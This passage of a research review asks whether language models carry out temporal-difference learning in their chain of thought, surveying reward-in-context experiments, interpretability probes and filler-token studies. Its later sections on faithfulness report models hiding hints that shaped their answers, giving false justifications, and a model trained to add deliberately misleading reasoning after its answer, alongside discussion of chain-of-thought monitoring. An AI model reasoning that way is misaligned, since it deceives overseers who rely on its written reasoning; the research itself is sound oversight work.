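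None of these tests includes the newest frontier models, which may be much more reliable. The tests also use procedures that don't shrink errors, so their scores understate how well a model might do at TD if most of its mistakes are small.

### Iterative calculations in text

*Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) comes closest to testing Bellman updates in text. In its experiment, GPT-4 evaluated a policy in a small gridworld by describing each state's prospects and risks in words instead of giving it a numerical value. Every description began as "No evaluation information", and GPT-4 rewrote them in four rounds, each time using the descriptions of the next states. The final descriptions identified the best action in every state. The paper reports that this took far fewer rounds than conventional policy iteration. One reason may be that the descriptions covered dangers more than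 one step ahead, so a single verbal update could look further than a Bellman update. Because the values weren't numbers, the experiment can't show how errors accumulate.

Chen, Huang and Sun (2026), in *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation*, tested a numerical task that is closer to policy evaluation. They asked three models, without tools, to calculate the power supplied to an electrical network with three connection points. The standard textbook solution is the Gauss–Seidel method, which repeatedly updates each voltage using the latest values of the others until the voltages stop changing.

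Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, coming within 5% of the correct answer in 54% of 50 cases and within 1% in 10% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% in 38% of cases, whatever the prompt format. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, nearly always failed.

Two of the four prompt formats spelled out the procedure and asked for a table of every iteration. Gemini came within 5% in only 16% of the 50 cases with one of these formats and 22% with the other. But in a second run with 100 new cases, its best result, 53%, came from a prompt that asked for the iterations. So the experiments don't settle whether writing the iterations helps or hurts.

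The results also don't show where the mistakes occurred, because the researchers scored only the final answer. Some of the errors look systematic. With one prompt, Claude missed every answer for reactive power by more than 20%, although its average error for real power was the second lowest of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Real and reactive power are parts of one complex number that the model calculates after the voltages have converged. Further iterations can't correct a mistake made at that stage, or one made when setting up the equations.

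Some failures have little to do with arithmetic. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes a reasoning model that had to calculate a fourth root to 450 decimal places with Newton's method. The model set out the method correctly, then wrote the same sequence of digits over and over.

No published study seems to have measured how accurately a language model carries out numerical TD updates in text. Researchers could give a model a trajectory, a step size and a number of decimals, then compare each estimate it writes with an exact update of its previous estimate. That would measure e directly and show whether the accumulated error stays below e/(1 − r). *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for graph algorithms, testing models both on correct intermediate states and on states that result from their own earlier actions.

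### Executing, choosing and calling code

A model that gives a poor value estimate may have chosen the wrong method, or it may have chosen the right one and made mistakes in carrying it out. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated these possibilities with 40 kinds of algorithmic task. Six models solved each problem in three ways:

| Method | Accuracy |
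|---|---|
| Reasoning in ordinary language | 17.2% |
| Writing a program and working through it in text | 17.4% |
| Writing the same program and running it in Python | 48.8% |

Writing a program made no clear difference when the model still had to work through it in text. Running the same program in Python nearly tripled accuracy, so much of the difficulty came from executing the program. But more than half of the answers were still wrong, which means the programs were often wrong. Most of the models were small or already old in 2026.

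Iterative numerical problems show the same division. In *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 engineering problems whose equations must be solved by iteration. When the models predicted the answers directly, the mean relative error was between 0.77 and 1.26. When they only set up the equation and chose a starting value, and a program ran Newton's method, the error was between 0.23 and 0.30. Most of the remaining error must come from the equations and starting values the models supplied, since a computer makes almost no arithmetic mistakes. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) likewise found that models often produce nearly optimal solutions that violate numerical requirements, and recommends leaving exact calculation to conventional algorithms.

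*Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies this division of labour to reinforcement learning. A program estimates transition probabilities by counting transitions in recorded conversations, and finds the best policy with methods such as value iteration. The language model takes part in the conversations but doesn't perform the Bellman updates, so good decisions by the system aren't evidence that a language model can evaluate a policy in its chain of thought.

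Outside help can also make execution in text more reliable without replacing it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. The system made a separate request for each move, discarded suspicious responses and sampled more until one answer was a fixed number of votes ahead. The puzzle needs this strict checking because a single wrong move can ruin the solution, whereas TD can tolerate small random mistakes without it.

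## Do large language models learn values this way in practice?

No published experiment appears to show a pretrained language model generating a value estimate, correcting it by TD and carrying the result into the next step. Some models give better answers when the prompt contains their earlier attempts and rewards, and some have internal signals that resemble TD errors, but methods other than TD could also explain both findings.

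### Improving from rewards in the prompt

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model improves when it sees how its earlier attempts scored. The model attempts a task, receives a number labeled "Reward", and tries again with its earlier attempts and rewards in the prompt. In the main version, it receives alternating instructions to give a new kind of answer and to give the best answer in light of the highest rewards.

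One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote its solutions step by step. The same model, prompted separately, scored each step from 0 to 3 for how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. The methods with repeated attempts had 50 tries at each of 100 problems, and a problem counted as solved if any try succeeded.

| Method | Problems solved |
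|---|---|
| One short chain of thought | 6% |
| One long chain of thought | 47% |
| Repeated attempts with written reflections (Reflexion) | 44% |
| Repeated attempts with written self-criticism (Self-Refine) | 47% |
| Independent attempts (Best-of-N) | 49% |
| Repeated attempts with rewards in the prompt | 90% |

The method also did well in creative writing, where an automatic judge preferred its texts to Reflexion's 59% of the time and to the best of many independent attempts 94% of the time. In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, it beat the other methods by about 20%.

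In the Game of 24, a longer chain of thought raised the success rate from 6% to 47% without any rewards. Whether chain of thought helps a model learn from rewards is less clear. Song and colleagues ran five ablations, each removing or changing one part of their method, but none removed the chain of thought. They did test Qwen3-32B with and without its reasoning mode on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Rewards in the prompt raised its score from 22.5% to 46.7% without reasoning and from 66.6% to 80.0% with it. The gain with reasoning may be smaller only because the score had less room to improve, but it doesn't suggest that reasoning amplifies the effect of rewards. Self-Refine scored slightly higher with reasoning, at 83.3%.

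The 0-to-3 scores in the Game of 24 are value estimates of a kind, because they indicate how promising a partial solution is. But GPT-4.1 produced each score directly and didn't correct it using the score of the next step. The written chain contained arithmetic on the four numbers but no sequence of improving value estimates.

### How much the rewards matter

Song and colleagues found that performance dropped when they set all rewards to zero. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, reached a different conclusion with a stricter test. They had Qwen-3.5-9B repeatedly attempt programming tasks and ScienceWorld with true rewards, random rewards, no rewards, or flipped rewards that gave the worst attempts the highest scores. In every case, the model did better than with independent attempts. Flipped rewards did slightly worse than true ones on both programming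 benchmarks, while random rewards did about as well as true ones.

In a second test, six models saw the same five earlier attempts with true, random or flipped rewards. True rewards beat independent attempts in 147 of 360 combinations of model and task, but they beat both random and flipped rewards in only 14 of those 147. If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, chance alone would produce about 49 such cases. Ties probably explain the low number, because Kwon and colleagues counted them as cases where the reward made no difference. This comparison therefore can't rule out small effects.

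Their measurements of copying are more informative. When the prompt contained ten earlier programs without rewards, 34.3% of the new programs matched one of them, compared with 16.3% when the prompt contained no programs. True rewards made the model copy the best program slightly more often and the worst slightly less often, so it did use the rewards. But flipping a program's reward changed how often the model copied it by at most 1.4 percentage points, while moving the best program to the end of the list increased how often the model copied it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

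Kwon and colleagues also shuffled the middle parts of earlier attempts. TD learning depends on which state followed which, so a TD learner should do worse on shuffled data. In ScienceWorld, the average return was higher with shuffled attempts (−38.6) than with the originals (−42.2). However, attempts at different tasks gave −43.0, so the original attempts may have contained little the model could use.

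The two papers used different models, instructions and numbers of earlier attempts, any of which could explain why they disagree about rewards. Kwon and colleagues tested small open models and mid-range commercial ones, but none above 100 billion parameters. Even a large effect of rewards would not show that a model estimates values by TD. In the programming tasks, each attempt is a single action with an immediate reward, so a model can improve by imitating the best attempt without predicting any later reward.

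Bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards, also test how well models use rewards. In *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), GPT-4 with a basic prompt stopped trying the best option in more than 60% of runs. In other failures, models kept choosing all options about equally often. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that models could pick good options in small problems but did worse in moderately large ones. Reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models of the same size from the same provider. Summary statistics in the prompt also help, which suggests that part of the difficulty is computing each option's average reward from raw data. Policy evaluation in a bandit problem consists of estimating these averages.

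### TD errors inside Llama

Better answers reveal little about how a model reached them, so other researchers have looked inside the network. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2024) studied Llama 3 70B, which learned from text and had no special training for these tasks. In the first task, the model chose left or right to reach one of two states, with no reward, and then chose again for a reward. To do well, it had to connect its first choice with a reward one step later.

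The larger Llama model played 100 games of 30 episodes each, with random choices in the first seven episodes. It often found the best policy, while the 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance. Demircan and colleagues then fitted simple learning rules to the larger model's choices. Q-learning fitted better than a rule that considered only immediate rewards, and much better than a rule that repeated earlier choices.

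To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal vector, here 8,192 numbers, as a combination of a few active features. These features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. In the 34th of Llama's 80 layers, one feature's activation had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learning model. The activation rose and fell when rewards or transitions changed unexpectedly.

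Setting the TD feature to zero made Llama earn less and behave less like Q-learning. Setting the feature least correlated with TD errors to zero did not make Llama behave less like Q-learning. Holding the TD feature at −10 also weakened the signals of action values and TD errors in later layers. These interventions show that the TD feature affects Llama's choices, but the least correlated feature may be a weak control if it is rarely active. A better control would be a feature that is as active as the TD feature but unrelated to TD errors.

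Two further tasks gave similar results:

- Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5-by-5 grid, and predicted them less well when the prompt contained random rewards. Setting four TD-like features to zero clearly reduced its accuracy, while removing four control features had little effect.
- Llama predicted the next point on a random walk through a network of points, with no rewards at all. Setting one TD-like feature to zero lowered its accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The best possible accuracy was about 25%, since each point had about four neighbours.

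If Llama does use TD in these tasks, it uses it as new data arrive. The Q-learning model makes one correction for each new transition, and Llama writes only its choice of action, or nothing at all. In the construction by Xie and colleagues, the data stay fixed, and each generated token makes another correction from the same trajectory. Demircan and colleagues didn't test for this repetition, and they say it is an open question how Llama computes its TD-like signals.

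### Why a matching signal does not identify the update

A system can produce TD errors without learning by TD. Suppose a model reads the trajectory A, A, B, B, A from the two-state example, counts the transitions and solves the two Bellman equations directly. It gets values of 1.5 and 0.5 without making any updates. If it then uses these values to compute the TD error for each transition, it gets 0.25 for every move to A and −0.25 for every move to B.

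These errors correlate at 0.96 with the attention scores that produce the fourth token in the TD construction, and above 0.99 with those that produce the tenth. A researcher who found this signal inside the model could easily conclude that it was running TD.

The same problem affects the random-walk task. Llama's features correlated more strongly with the successor representation (at most 0.62) than with the transition probabilities (at most 0.49). The successor representation is the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits discounted. TD can learn it, but a model can also calculate it from transition counts. The result therefore suggests that Llama predicts more than one step ahead, but it doesn't show how Llama learned to do so.

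Removing a feature tests whether later computation needs it, but this would impair any method that uses prediction errors, so it can't single out TD. Under TD, if each state has its own feature, an error δ after leaving a state should change that state's estimate by αδ and leave the other estimates alone, so doubling the error should double the change. To test this, researchers would have to set the error signal to several sizes and measure the change in each value estimate. Demircan and colleagues measured whether correlations weakened, which is a much less specific effect.

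### Value signals in reasoning models

More recent work has found signals in reasoning models that track whether the model will succeed. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, defined the value of a partial solution as the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it continues. They trained a small network to predict this value from the model's internal activity, and found that it needed less than 1% of the neurons. Setting 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers, while doing the same to random neurons reduced it only to 74.6%. In a separate test, factual recall hardly changed.

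Xu and colleagues also found neurons that tracked the change in value from one paragraph of reasoning to the next. Using these neurons to choose among four continuations at each step raised average accuracy across three models from 66.1% with random choice to 72.3%. They call the causal evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons they removed may overlap with neurons with unusually large activity.

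This work uses TD terms but doesn't show a model learning by TD. The researchers used TD to train their value probe, and the language model itself may work differently. The signal also changes for a different reason than in the TD construction, where the states and their true values stay the same and only the estimates improve. When a model finds a key step in a proof, its chance of success rises because it has reached a better state.

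Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a related signal in Qwen3-8B. They used a second model to help write 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant had to discover a hidden rule from rewards of +1 and −1. They compared Qwen3-8B's internal activity just before and just after the assistant's text met the rule. The difference gave a direction that also tracked the model's confidence on mathematics problems. Pushing the activity towards low value made the model backtrack more often, and pushing it towards high value had the opposite effect. A reasoning model could use such a signal to decide when to change its approach, but these results don't show how it computes or corrects the signal.

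*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) also uses probes to separate success from failure at each step of a language model agent's work. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that probes could read the scores in a prompt from the later layers of several models. These probes were applied at the position of the score itself, so the result shows that the number remains available in those layers, but not how the models use it.

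### Estimating values by simulation

A language model can also estimate values by simulating what will happen. Brooks, Walls and colleagues built an agent that does this with Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, in *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration* (2022). *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes the agent as a combination of three prompted models, one each for the policy, the transitions and the rewards.

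To evaluate an action, the agent prompts Codex with examples of past transitions to predict the reward, whether the episode ends, and the next state. It then prompts Codex with recent behaviour to predict the next action. Repeating these steps produces a simulated episode, and the discounted sum of its rewards is the value estimate. The agent does this for every possible action, takes the action with the highest estimate, and adds the real outcome to its data.

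The agent learned good policies in six small tasks, including a 3-by-3 maze and a simple game of catching a ball. A version that looked up past transitions instead of querying Codex failed on at least one of them, which suggests that Codex could generalise to situations missing from the data. The smaller language models learned only the simplest task. On some tasks the prompts needed hints, such as whether the current state was the goal.

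This evaluates a policy by generating tokens, but it uses a Monte Carlo method. Each estimate comes from the rewards in an imagined episode and doesn't use an earlier estimate of the next state's value. More tokens extend the episode or start another one, whereas each token in the TD construction improves an existing estimate.

The two methods also converge at different rates. In the two-state example, the discounted reward from a single imagined episode starting in A has a standard deviation of about 0.29 around the true value of 1.5. Averaging takes 100 times as many episodes to reduce the typical error tenfold. With α = 1, TD takes about eight more tokens to bring its estimate ten times closer to the fixed point.

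### Values written as prose

The method in *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* is closer to TD, because it updates the written assessment of a state from existing assessments of possible next states.

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini used this method to move through two mazes. When the model chose moves directly, its average returns were −27.3 and −27.1. When it looked three steps ahead along eight random paths before each move, they improved to −11.2 and −12.2. The gains came from simulating additional paths, and the model assessed the end of each path directly rather than going through a fixed trajectory repeatedly.

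Another experiment did repeat the updates, but through training. Researchers trained a small Llama model to assess positions in the board game Breakthrough on a 5-by-5 board. A larger model combined the small model's assessments of later positions into better assessments of earlier ones. The researchers trained the small model on these improved assessments and repeated the process. The small model's accuracy in judging which side was ahead rose above 85%, compared with 61% for the best model without this training. The improvement came from changing the network's parameters, which stay fixed in chain-of-thought TD.

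### Other explanations for the same results

Researchers have to rule out several simpler explanations before they can attribute a model's improvement to TD:

- The model may already know a good strategy, and the rewards may only help it recognise which one to use. The Game of 24 is a well-known puzzle, and the first task given to Llama resembles a standard psychology experiment. Song and colleagues tried to exclude this by asking for abstracts of papers published after the model's training data ended. The texts became more similar to the real abstracts over 200 attempts, while independent attempts soon stopped improving. The model can't have remembered those abstracts, but it could have kept the phrases that scored well without estimating the value of any state.
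- The model may continue a pattern, as in the copying that Kwon and colleagues measured. Numerical estimates could cause the same problem. A model that has written 0.5, 0.81 and 1.02 might guess that the next number is a little higher without going back to the data.
- More attempts also give more chances to succeed. This can't fully explain the Game of 24 results, since 50 independent attempts solved only 49% of the problems. Asking for different answers without giving rewards also did worse than the full method.

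A model asked directly for values could evaluate the policy by another method, such as solving the Bellman equations or averaging the rewards that followed each state.

### A test that could separate them

In a better test, researchers would ask a model to evaluate a fixed policy from a trajectory in the prompt, and compare every intermediate estimate with the one TD predicts. The states should have invented names, and the transitions and rewards should be random, so the model can't remember an answer. Researchers could ask the model to revise a list of estimates several times without telling it which method to use.

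The final estimates alone exclude some explanations. On the trajectory A, B, B, B, A, batch TD converges to about (1.14, 0.29). Averaging the discounted rewards that followed each state gives (1, 0), and a model that knew the true values would output (1.5, 0.5). But solving the Bellman equations with the observed frequencies gives the same result as TD, so neither the final estimates nor a statistical floor that falls as the trajectory gets longer would distinguish TD from this direct solution.

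The rate of convergence is more informative. On the trajectory A, A, B, B, A with α = 1, reducing the slowest part of the error tenfold takes about 8 updates with a discount factor of 0.5, 45 with 0.9 and 459 with 0.99. Solving the two equations takes the same number of steps whatever the discount factor. Since the model's step size is unknown, researchers would have to fit it on some of the processes and use it to predict the model's estimates on the others.

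Changing an estimate halfway through gives the clearest comparison. If researchers replace the current estimates with (3, 3) on the trajectory A, B, B, B, A, each method predicts a different response:

| Method | Next estimates for A and B |
|---|---|
| Batch TD with α = 1 | (2.875, 1.875) |
| Bellman updates with the observed frequencies | (2.5, 1.5) |
| Solving the equations or averaging past rewards | No effect from the change |
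| Continuing the pattern of earlier numbers | Depends on the numbers, not on the rewards |

Batch TD lowers the estimate for B nine times as much as the estimate for A, whatever the step size, while Bellman updates lower it only three times as much. The ratios differ because the agent leaves B three times as often as A, and batch TD makes larger corrections to more common states. Changing the rewards at the same point would also show whether the model still uses the data.

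Asking a model for written estimates may lead it to use an iterative method that it would not otherwise use. Researchers should therefore repeat the test without asking for estimates, and try to read them from the model's internal activity instead. A probe should recover the current estimate at each step, not only the final answer. The probe may need to be nonlinear. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that long reasoning could make a success signal harder to read with a linear probe, and that a nonlinear probe sometimes recovered part of the signal.

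Internal estimates are also harder to replace. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied internal states from a chain of thought into a run in which the model answered directly. On average, only 17% of these states led to the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. If a similar replacement had no effect in the TD test, the method of replacement might be at fault. Researchers could check the method by first applying it to a small network trained to perform TD, where they already know which update to expect.

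## Is the written reasoning the computation that produces the answer?

A token in a chain of thought can be useful in three ways. Generating it gives the network another forward pass, it can store a result that later passes can use, and a person can read it to see what the network has computed so far.

In the construction by Xie and colleagues, the newest token leads to the next update and holds the weights from which that update starts. Anyone who knows the layout can read the current estimates from it. We can also predict exactly the effect of changing it. In the two-state example with α = 1, adding 1 to the newest estimate for A raises the next estimate for A by 0.625 and the next estimate for B by 0.125.

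In language models, a token can do one of these jobs without the others.

### Extra passes without meaning

Replacing the reasoning with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, that are the same for every question tests whether extra computation helps even when the tokens carry no meaning. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a transformer with 34 million parameters on a task called 3SUM. The input is a list of vectors of digits, and the network must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The network reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer but failed without them, even with five times as many training steps.

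The network can add one pair of vectors at each dot, and the next layer can then look for a third vector that completes the sum. It learned to use the dots this way only when the training data also included worked solutions made of independent steps. Training on solutions in which each step depended on earlier results did not work.

Dots can't replace serial steps, because they are the same whatever the network computes and so can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. If we replaced the TD network's generated estimates with 20 copies of the starting token, which has zero weights, its next output would still be w₁ = (0.5, 0), the result of a single update. A deeper network might use filler positions for a parallel method such as repeated squaring.

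Pfau and colleagues noted that two commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. Many later models do gain, without special training for it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, and Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, made models answer without written reasoning, either immediately or after filler such as dots or counting:

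| Model | Task | No filler | Filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Chain of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Chain of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nested arithmetic | 45.8% | 57.0% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4-digit multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 4-digit multiplication | 98.5% | 100.0% | Baherwani and colleagues |
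| Qwen3-235B | 4-digit multiplication | 69.6% | 69.2% | Baherwani and colleagues |

Brauer and colleagues also examined the hidden states at the filler positions. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the hidden states of earlier layers to see which tokens they resemble. In the equation task, the value in the middle of the chain was among the top two numbers in 82% of the problems that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly.

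The researchers tested whether the answer depends on these hidden states by copying the stored attention keys and values for the dots from one problem into another. The answer that fitted the copied states rose from about 236th to 15th place among the model's predictions. The model gave that answer in only 6.4% of cases, and most of the other changes made its answer wrong. So the filler positions hold intermediate results that the model uses, but a reader can't see these results because the text contains only dots.

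In one of Baherwani and colleagues' tests, filler improved multiplication even when the filler positions could not receive any information from the question, so not all of the gain comes from work on the question. The benefit in that case may come from shifts in attention or position.

Written reasoning works differently from filler. In the equation task, each value became readable in the hidden states just before the model wrote it down. With filler dots, the values became readable through the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately. This comparison covers only one task, but it fits the theory that filler makes a single pass wider, while written results add serial steps.

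### Traces from the wrong problem

Tokens can also help when they have a clear meaning that doesn't fit the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the search algorithm A\*, and a correct path. The trace lists every cell the algorithm considers, so a program can check whether a generated trace is valid. They trained other models on shuffled traces, pairing each maze with the trace for a different maze.

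The table shows results on new mazes of the same type as in training. The first figure is the share of mazes solved, and the second is the share of those solutions that came with a valid trace.

| Training data | Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0%, no trace | – |
| Correct traces | 79.9%, 97.7% valid | 56.2%, 81.1% valid |
| Shuffled traces | 83.3%, none valid | 89.1%, none valid |

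Generating a trace helped a lot, even though the trace described the wrong maze. The models might use such a trace as filler, or its tokens might store something other than what they appear to mean. Editing the traces could have distinguished these possibilities, but the researchers didn't try it. When they varied the share of shuffled training traces, shuffling a few lowered accuracy and shuffling nearly all restored it, which suggests that consistent training data matter more here than correct traces.

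The models trained on correct traces usually generated valid ones on familiar mazes, even though a single wrong step among thousands of tokens makes a trace invalid. On mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only about half of the correct paths came with a valid trace.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions weakened the connection further. For the model trained on correct traces of cave-like mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces among its solutions fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. However, language models trained with such rewards have already been trained on human text, rather than starting from random parameters.

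### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model uses the text it writes by changing the text and letting the model continue. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning short to see whether the later steps matter, inserted mistakes to see whether the model relies on what it wrote, and paraphrased the reasoning to see whether the exact wording carries information beyond its ordinary meaning. The answers depended on the text considerably more in some tasks than in others.

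In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) report the experiment closest to the TD construction. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on long multiplication and on finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. The grid task uses dynamic programming, so each written value depends on earlier ones, as in a Bellman update.

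Removing every word that was neither a number nor a symbol hardly affected multiplication accuracy. Changing a number changed the later steps accordingly. When the researchers raised a carried digit from 2 to 4 in the calculation of 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, the answer a person would get using the altered digit.

The model did not use some of the values it wrote. When one factor was 1, it often copied the other factor instead of using the digits it had just computed. A trace can therefore include both values the model uses and values it writes only because the training examples contained them.

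An edit that leaves the answer unchanged is harder to interpret. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step rarely matters, because the model can recover the answer from other steps. In the TD construction, the answer recovers because later updates shrink the effect of the edit almost to zero. A researcher who looked only at the final answer would conclude that the network ignores its tokens, even though it reads the newest one at every step. When a procedure corrects its own errors, the effect of an edit is easiest to see in the step right after it.

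Some written reasoning comes after the model's answer is effectively fixed. In *Reasoning Theater*, a 2026 study cited by Baherwani and colleagues, researchers could decode the final answer from a model's activations well before a monitor could detect it in the text.

### Influences that the text leaves out

A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If the model switches to the hinted answer, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic used six kinds of hint in a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

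*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the method to 12 open models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and differed more by type of training and model family than by size. They also depend on how researchers count a mention. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

These tests measure how well the text informs a reader, not whether the model uses it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an unmentioned hint may show only that the text is incomplete, since any short description of a large parallel computation leaves things out. A TD token is incomplete in this way because it holds the new estimates but not the step size or the transitions that changed them.

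Reasoning that omits what influenced an answer is more misleading when it gives a different reason instead. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models sometimes do this on ordinary questions with no planted hints, justifying answers that came from a systematic bias without mentioning the bias.

Public evidence on the newest models is thin. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Hint tests can also become less informative as models improve. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less often than earlier models, although the paper's title is more favourable to the method.

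### Tasks that need written steps

The hints in these studies are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. Models are less able to do this on harder tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought, because that is the only route from a transformer's last layers back to its first.

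*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B on mathematics problems that they could not solve, and gave them clues to the answers. Some clues required several steps, such as counting the characters in a sentence and adding 4,002. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the text plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

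This standard is weaker than Anthropic's, which required a mention of the clue. By Anthropic's standard the models were still unreliable, even on complex clues. But an automatic detector reading the text caught 99.3% of the cases in which a model used a clue, and raised false alarms in 3.8% of the others. METR's prompt pushed the models to use the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more often.

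Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When given simple hints to wrong answers, models gave those answers without mentioning the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often, with the largest increase in GPT-5.5. For hints that required a calculation, the increase was at most 5 points. The models may have been unable to work out the complex hints without writing down the steps, or they may have ignored them, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

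Whether a task needs written steps also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing anything down, unlike most of the other models. As models do more in a single pass, fewer tasks require them to write out intermediate results.

### A necessary token can still mislead

A model can depend on its tokens without using them in their ordinary sense. A small change to the TD construction shows how. Let S be any invertible matrix, and let each token hold u = Sw instead of the weights w. We replace the two identity blocks in Q that act on the weights, −I and I, with −S⁻¹ and S⁻¹, and the block αI in P with αS. The attention scores are still the TD errors, because Q recovers w from u. The output is now

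u_{k+1} = u_k + αS × (average of TD error times features) = S w_{k+1}

The network carries out the same updates. If S swaps the two entries, the first two generated tokens hold (0, 0.5) and (0.0625, 0.8125). A reader who assumed the usual order would wrongly conclude that B is worth more than A. Editing a token would change all the later ones, which would show that the network needs its tokens but wouldn't reveal the reader's mistake.

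The training in Xie and colleagues' experiments rules out this code because the loss treats the last token as a list of weights in the usual order, and the same matrices generate every token. A language model rewarded only for its final answer has no such constraint on its intermediate text. Its reasoning is probably readable largely because the model starts from human language, in which words have their usual meanings.

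Training can change how a model uses its written reasoning, as Baherwani and colleagues showed with Qwen3-235B. They rewarded correct answers but subtracted reward when the reasoning helped an untrained copy of the model find the answer. The model learned to state the correct answer early, write a word such as "wait", and then add false reasoning toward a wrong conclusion. The trained model used "wait" as a marker for the answer before it, while the untrained copy followed the false reasoning to the wrong answer.

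In other experiments, the model had an incentive to hide work on one question inside its reasoning about another. It never did, and found easier ways to raise its reward. Private codes can emerge, but these results don't suggest that they emerge easily. Developers could also introduce them deliberately. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to reason in reserved tokens that have no ordinary meaning.

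### State, thoughts and explanations

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) propose treating reasoning tokens as the state of a computation rather than a description of it. They compare a language model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The person would write down whatever helps with the next step, perhaps in abbreviations that nobody else understands, and leave out most of the work done in between.

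Zhu and colleagues' edited carries fit the view that a chain of thought is external state. Filler dots fit it less well, because they are the same for every problem and store nothing. The useful intermediate results are in the hidden states at the dots, and the network could recompute those states from the question at any time. A chain of thought is therefore external state only to the extent that its tokens change with the intermediate results, and editing those tokens is the only way to find out which of them the model reads.

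Levy and colleagues also argue that a state doesn't show how it was produced. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each number after the first depends on all the earlier ones. A program needs the first five to compute 42, but the list doesn't contain the rule for computing it. A program could also compute two numbers at a time and write down only every second one.

The same is true of a list of TD estimates. But someone who also has the trajectory can calculate what TD would do at each step and compare it with the next token. The list can then serve as evidence for an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed present chain of thought as a way to interpret models, and it criticises researchers for skipping this kind of check.

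*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) objects to the word "thoughts" because it encourages the assumptions that good steps cause good answers and that longer text means more work on a harder problem. The maze experiments give reasons to doubt both. For the model trained on mazes without loops, the rank correlation between trace length and problem difficulty was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on cave-like mazes.

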